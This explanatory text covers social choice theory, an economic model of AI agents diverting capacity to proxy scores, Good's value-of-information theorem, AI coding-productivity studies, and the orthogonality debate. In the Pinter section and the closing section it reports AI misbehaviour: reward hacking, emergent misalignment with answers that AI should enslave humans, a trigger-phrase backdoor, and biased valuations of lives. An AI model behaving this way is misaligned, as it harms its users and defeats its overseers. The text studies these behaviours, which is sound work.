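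We could try to avoid prices by asking each group only for its order of preference. Suppose one planner uses shortcuts, one keeps to the main road and one favors a toll road. The company earns a commission on tolls, so it ranks the toll road first, then shortcuts, then the main road. Drivers prefer shortcuts, then the main road, then the toll road. Residents rank the main road first. They put the toll road second, because some drivers will cut through their streets to avoid paying, and shortcuts last.

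If each group has one vote, the toll planner beats the shortcut planner by two votes to one, and the shortcut planner beats the main-road planner by the same margin. But the main-road planner also beats the toll planner by two to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle and there is no best planner.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. His theorem concerns rules that take any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options and produce one consistent ranking for the group. Arrow asked that such a rule meet three conditions:

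- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how individuals order those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

No rule meets all three conditions. Collective choice is still possible, since people can drop a condition or may happen to agree. The theorem also applies only to rules that use rankings alone. Rankings leave out how much each person cares, so a resident who can't sleep counts the same as a driver who saves ten seconds.

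John Harsanyi, another economist, used more information. In 1955 he assumed that each person, and society too, has preferences over risky prospects that satisfy the consistency rules for expected utility. He added that if everyone is indifferent between two prospects, society should be as well. Under these assumptions, society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ.

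The theorem doesn't supply the weights we would need to total the table this way, and rescaling a person's utilities leaves her preferences unchanged. Suppose the table's entries are utilities instead of dollars. If we halve the residents' numbers, their loss becomes 45 and the upgrade makes society better off by 25, although no resident's preferences have changed.

To set the scale, someone must judge how one person's loss compares with another's gain. Harsanyi thought people could do this by imagining they had an equal chance of being anyone in society. This is a reasonable way to be impartial, but they still have to compare being a resident with being a driver. Some comparisons are easy. For example, almost anyone would accept a ten-second delay for drivers to prevent a child's death. When the loss and the gain are closer in size, people who weigh them differently can agree on every fact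 about two systems and still disagree about which is better.

An upgrade that makes everyone better off avoids the problem. The company, the drivers and the residents could all prefer the new planner if it also kept traffic away from homes, and they wouldn't have to agree on how to add up their gains.

### When firms install too much AI

In the planner example, the harm falls on people outside the transaction. It can also fall on the firms themselves if each one's AI slightly raises a risk they all share. Pinter (2026) models this case in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*.

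In the model, each firm's owner installs some AI capacity and hands control of it to an AI agent. The agent does useful work with part of the capacity and diverts the rest to a task that earns it a proxy score, such as passing an evaluation without writing the software that the owner wanted. If A is the installed capacity and b is the diverted part, the agent chooses b to maximize

m × profit(A − b) + score(b),

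where m is the fraction of profits that the firm can expect to keep after allowing for a possible disaster. The agent diverts capacity until one more unit would add as much to its score as it would take from expected profits. The owner knows the agent's objective but can't enforce how it uses the capacity. The total amount that all agents divert raises the probability of a common loss, which destroys part of the economy's output.

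Market prices discourage diversion somewhat. When agents divert more capacity, firms have less useful AI for their employees to use, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to return to useful work.

The common loss has the opposite effect because it reduces profits but not the proxy score. As disaster becomes more likely, useful work is worth less to the agents, so they divert even more capacity. With one set of illustrative numbers, the economy can settle with about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity diverted, depending on what each agent expects the others to do.

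An owner deciding how much capacity to buy allows for diversion by her own agent, but she treats wages and the common risk as given. If all owners expand together, wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and increases diversion. The extra diversion makes a disaster more likely, which weakens the agents' incentive to work. People also face a greater chance of losing part of their income. Because no owner counts these effects, a small coordinated cut in capacity makes people better off in Pinter's one-sector economy, under conditions that keep the risk feedback from growing without limit. In his illustration, the best level of capacity is about 14% below the level owners choose on their own.

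Each owner's decision is sensible by her own objective, so improving her judgment would not solve the problem. If owners could prevent diversion altogether, the market would reach the right amount of capacity. The proxy score matters here in the same way as it does in formal models where the objective omits something people care about. But the model varies the amount of AI that firms install and the weight that agents give the proxy. It does not follow a single agent as it becomes more intelligent, so its results bear only indirectly on whether smarter systems would make things better or worse.

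Adding a second industry can reverse the result. Suppose one industry makes software and another devices, and consumers want the two together. More AI in the device industry means more devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. The software agents then earn more from useful work and divert less. In Pinter's numerical example, the software agents divert about 61% of their capacity and the device agents 0.25%. A small expansion in devices lowers total diversion and makes people better off, while a small expansion in software does the opposite.

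This reversal holds in 25 of the 27 variants that Pinter tried. Total diversion falls in only 14 of those 25, and in the other 11 the gain in production outweighs the added risk. The reversal disappears if buyers can easily substitute one product for the other, because a shortage of software then raises its price too little. A government that taxed AI capacity would need to know which industry it was taxing. In the example, a small tax on the software industry's AI helps, and so, overall, does a small tax on both industries' AI, but a small tax on the device industry's AI alone does harm.

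The model shows that such effects are possible, but gives little evidence of their size. The two-sector figures are illustrative. For the one-sector economy, Pinter asked four AI models, from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok families, to estimate the key quantities for 10,000 imaginary software firms. He collected three assessments from each. Their central estimates imply that agents would divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity, with a 0.1% to 1.3% annual chance of a common loss. Two of the AI models' 36 scenarios imply chances of about 68% and 83%.

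Pinter calls the exercise exploratory and acknowledges that the low diversion is largely an input, because he asked the models how much agents would divert if there were no common risk. The agreement among the 12 answers is also weak support, since the models may have learned from much of the same text. A better test would measure how much capacity real agents divert and whether they divert less when useful work pays more.

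## If the objective is right, does more intelligence always help?

The health-care algorithm and the agents in Pinter's model did harm because they pursued something other than what people wanted. If a system instead scores outcomes exactly as its user does, it seems obvious that making it smarter can only help her. This is a theorem for an ideal decision-maker when "smarter" means knowing more.

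### Good's theorem

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers an ideal decision-maker's expected score. It raises the score if the information might change the decision.

Suppose an agent must choose between two options. Option A yields 100 or 0 with equal chance, and option B always yields 60. If the agent doesn't know how A will turn out, it takes B, because A averages only 50. If it learns A's result before choosing, it takes A when A yields 100 and B otherwise, which raises its expected value from 60 to 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80.

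The general proof has the same form. Let U be the agent's score, a an action and m the message it might receive. Then

E[ maxₐ E(U | a, m) ] ≥ maxₐ E(U | a).

On the right side, the agent picks one action without seeing the message. On the left side, it picks the best action for each message, and the outer E averages over the messages. The left side can't be smaller, because an informed agent can ignore the message and take the action it would have taken without it. Better search helps for the same reason: an agent that finds a third option can turn it down.

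Others had the idea before Good. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds an early form of it in Hosiasson's 1931 paper, and the philosopher Frank Ramsey left an unpublished note with much the same result. In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, Graves (1989) extended the theorem to uncertain evidence, such as a half-heard announcement.

### Blackwell's ranking of information

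Good compared having information with having none, while Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) compares two sources of information. It calls one source more informative than another if people can achieve with the first anything they can achieve with the second, however they score their errors. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that this is equivalent to being able to reproduce the second source by adding random noise to the first, a condition that doesn't depend on anyone's objective. For example, a sharp photograph is more informative than a blurred copy of it, whatever the viewer wants to know.

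So one system can have more information than another whatever the objective, even though the universal-intelligence formula gave no such ranking of whole agents. But Blackwell's condition leaves many pairs unranked. Suppose one report predicts rain and another predicts the price of wheat. Adding noise to either report won't produce the other, so the condition doesn't rank them. A farmer deciding when to harvest may prefer the first, while a farmer deciding when to sell may prefer the second.

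### The same information with a different objective

Good's theorem applies only to the agent whose objective guides the choice. Suppose the agent's principal also receives 60 when the agent takes B, but loses 50 when the agent takes A and it pays the agent 100, and gets nothing when A pays the agent nothing. An uninformed agent takes B, so the principal gets 60. A fully informed agent takes A the half of the time it pays 100 and B otherwise, so the principal's expected payoff falls to 0.5 × (−50) + 0.5 × 60 = 5.

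The table also includes intermediate cases, in which the agent gets a tip about A that is only sometimes right and knows how reliable the tip is.

| Chance that the tip is right | Agent's expected payoff | Principal's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (useless) | 60 | 60 |
| 70% | 65 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 75 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 80 | 5 |

Each improvement in the tip helps the agent and hurts the principal. Most of the principal's loss comes at once, when the tip becomes more than 60% reliable and the agent starts acting on it. The agent would pay up to 20 for perfect information, and the principal would pay up to 55 to keep the agent from getting it. If the principal had the agent's payoffs, she would gain from every step down the table. The example illustrates Russell's distinction between machines that achieve their objectives and machines that achieve ours, while varying only the machine's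 knowledge.

### Costly and flawed reasoning

Even with the right objective, the theorem has conditions, and the first is that getting information uses no resources. Perfect information is worth 20 to the agent in the example, so an agent that spends 25 on research to get it ends up with 55, less than if it had taken B straight away. Analysis also takes time, so a chess player who analyzes a position perfectly can still lose on time.

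Some drawbacks are harder to notice. Someone who learns the ending of a detective novel gains information but loses the pleasure of guessing. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" as people usually state it, and looks for the hidden assumptions in the proof. A defender can answer that the theorem covers only information without drawbacks, and that the lost pleasure is a drawback to the reader. This answer saves the theorem but means it applies to fewer real decisions.

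The theorem also assumes that the agent reasons correctly about what it learns. Suppose the agent believes that a tip is 90% reliable when it is really no better than a coin toss. It then takes A half the time, averaging 50 when it does, so its expected payoff drops from 60 to 55 even though its objective hasn't changed. Similarly, a system that gets better at finding evidence but no better at judging it could serve its user worse.

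Good's ideal agent also has an exact probability for everything. Another agent might say only that the chance of rain is between 30% and 60%. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem doesn't extend to such agents under the plausible existing theories of how they should decide. This makes it hard to hold both that vague beliefs can be rational and that paying to avoid free evidence can't be.

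### When everyone knows too early

Another exception arises only when there is more than one person. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) describes an imaginary community in which everyone has the same amount of corn, the same beliefs and the same tastes. Next year's harvest will give each person 200 units with probability 0.6, or 80 units with probability 0.4. People can trade claims to corn in either kind of year, but they can't grow more.

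A person who secretly learns that next year's harvest will be good can sell her claims to corn that is delivered only if the harvest is bad, which she knows are worthless, and raise her consumption next year from 200 units to 333. If everybody learns it, nobody will buy those claims, and each person still eats 200 units. Hirshleifer concluded that the community should pay nothing for the forecast, although each member would pay a good deal to be the only one who had it.

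He then let people give up one unit of corn now to produce 2.5 extra units in either a good year or a bad one, but not both. Corn is worth more in a bad year, so everyone prepares for one. A public forecast of a good year is now useful because everyone can switch to preparing for the good year. A secret forecast isn't useful, because the person who has it still prepares for the bad year. She can sell her bad-year crop in advance to neighbors who don't know that it will never exist.

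Public knowledge harms people when it arrives before they have insured each other. Suppose a hill farm yields 100 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, a valley farm does the reverse, and both kinds of year are equally likely. If the two farmers agree to share, each is sure of 50. If a reliable forecast comes out before they sign, the farmer who expects a good harvest has no reason to share it. Before the forecast, each farmer's average harvest is still 50, but it now comes from an even chance of 100 or nothing. If we measure well-being by the square root of the harvest, average well-being falls from 7.1 to 5. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect.

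The loss comes from the two farmers deciding separately, not from a wrong objective or bad reasoning. It disappears if they sign before the forecast, or if one planner who cares about both can move grain between them afterwards. Early knowledge also lets people prepare for a shock by themselves, a benefit the example leaves out. *The Two Faces of Information* models both effects and finds conditions under which insurance protects people better than preparation does. Under those conditions, public information is bad for society even if it is free and exact.

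### The case for broad benefit

These exceptions are fairly narrow, and people who expect AI to bring broad benefit can accept all of them. They argue that much of what people want, such as cures and cheap energy, is out of reach mainly because nobody knows how to get it. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, that human intelligence improves a very wide range of outcomes and that AI can now add to it. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, hopes above all for faster scientific discovery.

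Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the most detailed version in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicts that "powerful AI" could make biological discoveries at least ten times faster, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He defines "powerful AI" as, among other things, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields.

The argument works if people get to choose what the intelligence is for. Andreessen takes this for granted, since he describes AI as a tool that people own and control. Even then, the owner may want something different from what the people affected by the tool want, as with the shortcuts through a residential area. Amodei treats whether people will get to choose as an open problem. He thinks the risks are the only thing between humanity and a very good future, and in a later essay, *The Adolescence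 of Technology*, he doubts whether society is mature enough to handle the power it is about to get.

Amodei also expects the benefits to have limits. Economists speak of the marginal return to labor, meaning the extra output from one more worker. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he proposes to think about intelligence in the same way, and compares it to an air force that hires more pilots when it has run out of planes. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator of his argument, lists five things that can run short:

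- Experiments take time. Cells divide at their own pace however clever the biologist is.
- Some questions need data that nobody has collected.
- Some systems, such as the weather, are too complex to predict far ahead.
- People may refuse to change, or the law may require their approval.
- Physical laws can't be broken.

Limits of this kind reduce the gain from more intelligence but don't turn it into a loss. Amodei expects them to restrict progress heavily at first and less over time, as intelligent systems find ways around everything except the laws of physics. Some of his readers think he still underrates what much smarter systems could do, because nobody can be confident that a given bottleneck can't be avoided.

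### More code, but fewer extra releases

Software is a good place to look for such limits because AI has greatly reduced the effort needed for one stage of the work, writing code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with one who had been about as active in the same week a year earlier. The table gives the extra effect of each kind of tool 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved bundle of changes, a pull request is a request for colleagues to review changes before they are added to the shared code, and a release is a version packaged for users.

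| | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +11% | +14% | +10% |
| Agents that work alongside the developer | +741% | +109% | +65% | +26% | +20% |
| Agents that work alone | +658% | +34% | +72% | +14% | not measured |

Added together, the tools raised commits by about 180% and releases by about 30%. The release figure excludes agents that work alone, because they can't issue releases. Without those agents, the rise in commits is about 140%, still several times the rise in releases. Part of the increase may come from developers adopting tools when they are about to be busy. Developers who adopted Docker, a programming tool without AI, made 23% more commits.

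Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking numbers with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the next stage grows by a factor of

[0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25]^(−1/3).

The constants were chosen to fit the autocomplete results. The power of −3 means the two inputs are poor substitutes, like bicycle frames and wheels. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, and applying the formula five times turns this into a 9.1% increase in releases. If A were infinite, so that writing code took no effort, releases would rise by only 9.5%.

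The model is highly simplified, as the researchers stress, but it shows why a better code writer may add so little. It also shows where larger gains could come from. The agents that work alongside developers beat the model's predictions for files, commits and pull requests, apparently because they help with those later stages directly. Demirer and colleagues think the gap between code and releases may narrow as AI takes over more of the chain, which is what Amodei's account would lead us to expect. For now, Demirer advises companies to move people to the bottlenecks at the end of the process, according to Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

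Releasing more software only helps if people use it. New apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but each month's new apps together still received about the same number of ratings in their first three months. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have no attention left for them, and the data don't show which. By this measure, an app that someone wrote for herself and four friends would count as a failure even if it suited them perfectly. The study also leaves out software that companies write for internal use.

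### One company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at what happens between writing code and releasing it, using the records of 802 developers at one mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI, and chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure.

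Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a factor of 2.09, but some of that growth would have happened anyway or had other causes. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month, their preferred estimate was a factor of 1.46, of which about 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI and the rest as use accumulated. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them. The firm also put no limit on AI spending, so most companies should probably expect a smaller increase.

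The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Developers worked about one extra day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues take this as evidence that the extra work was real, but they note that none of their checks measures the value of the added code.

Much of the extra work fell on reviewers. The firm's pull requests tripled while its pool of reviewers grew by half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on in writing fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so quality did not suddenly collapse, but that measure would miss faults that take months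 to surface.

Human review has declined more in some places than in others. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects at 224 organizations and found that people reviewed pull requests with traces of AI use less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap, so a few very prolific accounts may be responsible for it.

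*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that AI reviewers remove the difficulty of keeping up with pull requests. Its interviews suggest that teams turn to AI review because they already have more pull requests than they can handle. Many reviewers also use AI to understand the changes they review, and 89% of those surveyed check whether the AI's comments are valid, which takes up some of their already scarce attention.

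## Does a more intelligent system come to have better goals?

In the examples so far, a system's objective stayed the same while its capability grew. Many people expect a very intelligent machine to notice when its goal is bad and adopt a better one. If they are right, designers don't have to choose a good objective, because a capable enough system will correct a bad one.

### Bostrom's thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued against the expectation that a more intelligent system will have better goals. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a step toward something else. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the axes of a graph, at right angles ("orthogonal") to each other,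 where nearly every point stands for a possible agent. His examples include an AI that only wants to count the grains of sand on Boracay and a better-known one that only wants to make as many paperclips as possible.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. If the word included good judgment about which ends to have, his thesis would be false by definition. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning around it, which is all that Bostrom's definition requires.

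Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis draws on David Hume, the 18th-century philosopher, who thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Someone who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry. On this view, a machine could learn every fact, including what people consider good, without acquiring a new desire. But the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate action. An agent might have other desires that outweigh those beliefs, or it might be highly intelligent without ever forming them.

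### Any scoring rule can drive the search

A more practical argument starts from how planners work. In Soares's simple system, an engineer can replace the scoring function and leave the prediction and the search as they are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, defends the thesis along these lines in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. We would predict how many paperclips each plan would produce and search for a plan that produces many. A machine whose search maximizes the number of paperclips can do the same without being paid.

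If an engineer changes a route planner's objective from minimizing travel time to maximizing the number of left turns in an hour's drive, the planner will use the same map and search to find a route full of left turns. A better map would help it find a route with even more.

Yudkowsky separates a weak form of the orthogonality thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that there is a possible agent for any goal an agent could work toward, which excludes contradictory goals such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even. The strong form is that such an agent need not be any more complicated or less efficient than the goal itself requires. The strong form would be false if, for example, a paperclip maker needed a blind spot to stop it from noticing that paperclips are pointless, and the blind spot made it worse at planning.

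The argument from planners is convincing for the weak form, since engineers can write down a planner with a separate scoring rule. It is less informative about language models, because nobody can identify the part of a language model that holds its goals.

The orthogonality thesis also leaves open whether an agent would keep its goal after thinking about it. Defenders argue that an agent has to judge a change of goal by some standard, and that its standard is its current goal. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a paperclip maker considering whether to switch to protecting ecosystems. It compares the two choices by how many paperclips each would lead to, so it usually keeps its current goal.

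A machine does sometimes have reason to change its goal. In one of Häggström's examples, a stronger AI threatens to destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip it finds, but offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the paperclip maker adopts a new goal. The paperclip maker accepts because this leads to more paperclips. Bostrom adds that an agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it. In both cases the agent chooses the new goal because it serves the old one, so the new goal is better for people only by luck.

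### What is possible and what is likely

The orthogonality thesis is about which agents could exist, not how likely they are, just as 100 heads in a row is possible but very unlikely. Yudkowsky stresses that the thesis applies to good goals as much as bad ones, so people can build a kind AI, but they can also try and fail.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses defenders of the orthogonality thesis of arguing that intelligence doesn't guarantee good motives, which is plausible, and then writing as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. The post concludes that people may be giving work on AI too much priority as a result. The criticism is fair if someone argues from the thesis alone. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, avoids the problem by treating the difficulty of alignment as a separate premise, namely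 that it is hard to give an AI the values its designers want, or at least hard to be sure of success before releasing it. Tarsney thinks it is still unclear whether eliminating unwanted tendencies will be hard.

*Orthogonality is Expensive* gives a reason to expect that goals and intelligence won't be completely independent in real systems. A system that could serve every goal equally well would have to be fully general, which would take too much computing power. Designers can use less by specializing a system for the patterns it will often encounter. This counts against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis as a forecast, but it doesn't favor good goals, because a company can specialize a system for selling advertisements as easily as for curing diseases.

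The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects to what he calls the practical version of the orthogonality thesis. In a remark quoted in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, he says that anyone who accepts it can't see education as a way of making people morally better. But education may improve people because they already care about others to some extent, and learning shows them whom they have overlooked. A machine without that concern could learn the same things and use them to pursue other goals, including harmful ones.

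### If knowing the good were enough

Some philosophers think that moral truths exist independently of what anyone wants, a view called moral realism. If they are right, a superintelligent machine might discover these truths and act on them. Häggström points out that this requires three things:

- Objective moral truths exist.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them is compelled to act on them, a view called moral internalism.

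Philosophers dispute all three. If we gave the first an even chance of being true, and each of the others an even chance if the ones before it held, the chance of all three being true would be one in eight. Häggström calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He doubts it, but admits that if it held, most of his argument would fail. He also admits that his defense of stable goals is partly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a goal that moral insight won't change.

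The answer depends largely on internalism, the view that anyone who recognizes a moral truth is motivated by it. If internalism is false, a machine whose only goal is to win at the board game Go might learn that killing people breaks a true moral law and still have no motivation to obey it. Bostrom thinks his orthogonality thesis could survive even if moral truths motivate everyone who fully understands them, because an agent could be a superb planner and lack the faculty needed for that understanding. Skill at planning is what makes a machine powerful, whichever ability we call intelligence. Yudkowsky writes on Arbital that defining "intelligence" to exclude a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would not reduce what that machine could do.

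Even a machine that found the true morality might not be good for people. Bostrom considered what would follow if pleasure were the only thing of value. A superintelligence that acted on this would turn as much matter as possible into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are unlikely to be the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so it would have a moral reason to replace us.

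### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom defines it but think people misuse it. They reconstruct the usual argument for an existential risk (a risk of human extinction) from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

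"Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality: Can We Have It Both Ways?" (Müller and Cannon, 2021) argues that the standard argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The premise that AI could escape human control is about general intelligence, which covers everything the human mind can do, including reflecting on goals. The other premise, the orthogonality thesis, holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. It is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, it doesn't follow from them that AI is an existential risk.

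They argue that using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout doesn't help. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second looks false, because people reflect on their goals and revise them, and a superhuman mind should be able to do the same. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful, because chess programs are already superhuman yet have no information about the world beyond the board.

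Müller and Cannon consider a superintelligent Go player. People who worry about AI imagine it deciding to rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or to kill all humans to improve its chances of winning. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can think of these plans can't also realize that killing everyone is bad.

Häggström answers that the machine can consider the idea, but whether it agrees depends on what "bad" means. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", the machine will reject the statement as false. If it means "causes suffering", the machine can agree and still carry on, because avoiding suffering isn't one of its goals. He therefore thinks instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, since every aspect of intelligence he can identify would serve some goal. A defender can add that the chess program is harmless because its skill is narrow. A machine that planned equally well in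 the wider world would be more dangerous, even if its only goal were still to win at chess.

Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people change their goals. Bostrom suggests that this may often happen because we don't know exactly what our goals are. A lawyer who becomes a teacher may have discovered what she wanted all along. But some people seem to change more deeply, and nobody has shown that an older desire explains every case. Human experience shows that reflection can change the goals of some minds, but not that it would change the goals of every mind or always improve them.

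In *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang (2026) responds to a similar objection, which he calls the intelligence-completeness thesis. It holds that a smart enough agent will consider the long term and the people it affects, because ignoring them gets in the way of almost any goal. He first cites the orthogonality thesis, but the dispute is about whether that thesis is true. He also argues that language models still flatter their users and make things up after several years of large gains in capability, though he offers no new data. The objection is partly right, since even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have reason to treat people well while it needed their help.

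### Goals that change with learning

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor rejects the picture of two independent axes for a different reason. She argues that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading all agents to the same ones. On Bostrom's graph, the axes for intelligence and values would meet at an oblique angle, rather than being perpendicular or parallel.

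One of her arguments is that an intelligent agent has a reason to remove inconsistencies from its preferences, and that doing so changes them. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. If he starts with juice, he will pay a little to trade it for coffee, then a little more to trade the coffee for tea and the tea for juice. He ends up with the drink he started with and less money.

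She also points out that we express goals in concepts that learning can replace. A villager who wants to please the river god has to reconsider his goal when he learns that rain in the mountains causes the floods. He might decide that he really wanted to prevent floods, or that he wanted to show respect for something larger than himself, and he can't work out which just from knowing what causes the floods.

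A third argument is that beliefs and values are interchangeable as explanations of behavior. Suppose a woman carries an umbrella. She may think the chance of rain is 50% and mind getting wet a little, rating it 2 on a scale of badness. Or she may think the chance is 10% and mind a lot, rating it 10. The chance multiplied by the rating is 1 either way, so we can't tell from her behavior which is true. Taylor reasons that if intelligence changes beliefs, and beliefs and values are interchangeable in this way, then values are unlikely to be independent of intelligence.

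Defenders can accept much of this. Consistency limits the form of an agent's preferences but not their content, so a perfectly consistent paperclip maker is still possible. The umbrella example shows that an observer can't always separate beliefs from values, but an engineer who writes a predictor and a scoring rule as separate programs can. Taylor considers this argument weaker than the one about consistency. The argument about concepts is harder to answer, because there is no generally accepted way to translate an old goal into new concepts. Taylor says she would change her mind on this point if someone found one.

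Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are only about 3 degrees apart, which would mean that values nearly converge, but she says it isn't clear what the number measures. Her thesis also gives little reason to hope that machines will correct their own goals. Wei Dai commented on the essay that alignment matters as much as ever if mature superintelligences can end up with different values and we would want only some of those values.

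### Values that come with evolved intelligence

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that real intelligence requires values. In living things, the two evolved together because both served survival. Animals' eyes pick out food and danger rather than recording everything in view equally, so values filter what an animal notices.

Heylighen thinks any intelligent system needs such a filter because there are too many possibilities to examine. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each turn and about 60 turns can unfold in 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, ways. In the real world, the number of possibilities has no such limit, so a machine that compared every possible plan by its paperclip output would never finish.

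Heylighen argues that language models avoid this problem because they learn from human writing, which contains people's values as well as their knowledge. A model asked to design a paperclip factory goes straight to plans that people would find sensible. It won't suggest using human flesh as a raw material, because almost nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models.

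A planner can't check every possible plan, so it needs a filter, but that filter doesn't have to consist of human values. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with only the results of its games as a reward. It learned which moves were worth considering for the goal of winning. An AI built to make paperclips could learn in the same way which plans are worth considering.

Heylighen's account of evolution doesn't support the idea that intelligence brings better values either. An intelligent species gets the values that helped its ancestors reproduce, and he thinks natural selection promotes selfishness and competition, which he considers the source of humanity's wars and struggles for power.

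His argument is stronger as a forecast about language models. They learn a great deal about human values from text, and developers then reward answers that people approve of. He also warns that forcing a model to maximize a single measure would encourage it to exploit loopholes. Experiments are needed to find out how firmly models hold the values they learn.

### Evidence from language models

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or saving lives, and asked models of different sizes to choose between pairs. They presented each pair in both orders, since a model may favor whichever option comes first. They checked how well a single score for each outcome could explain a model's choices.

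The scores fitted more capable models better. Loops like the one with tea, coffee and juice also became rarer, and in the largest models their estimated probability was below 1%. This agrees with Taylor's claim that intelligence makes preferences more consistent.

The preferences weren't necessarily good ones. The researchers calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, which its developers surely never intended. A model can become more consistent by applying a bad preference more reliably.

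More capable models also had preferences more like one another's. The models learned from much of the same text, which could explain this similarity as well as convergence on the truth could. The larger models also differed from the smaller ones in their training, so the study can't isolate the effect of intelligence. A forced choice between two sentences may not predict what a model will do on a real task.

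Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with a security flaw and didn't mention the flaw. To see whether the model's values had changed, they then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

On eight questions the researchers selected, the new model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original model gave none. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans. On a broader set of questions the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. Another AI model graded the answers, so the exact rates depend partly on how that model graded them.

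Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. The implied intention to deceive apparently made the difference, since the code in the class examples was insecure too. The researchers also trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. Its other answers also became misaligned only when the phrase was there.

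This result poses a difficulty for Heylighen's view, because a small amount of training undid some of the good behavior he expects from language models by default. It also suggests that a model's values aren't separate from the rest of what it learns, since training it to write bad code changed what it said about humanity. Models can develop similar misbehavior by learning to hack rewards.

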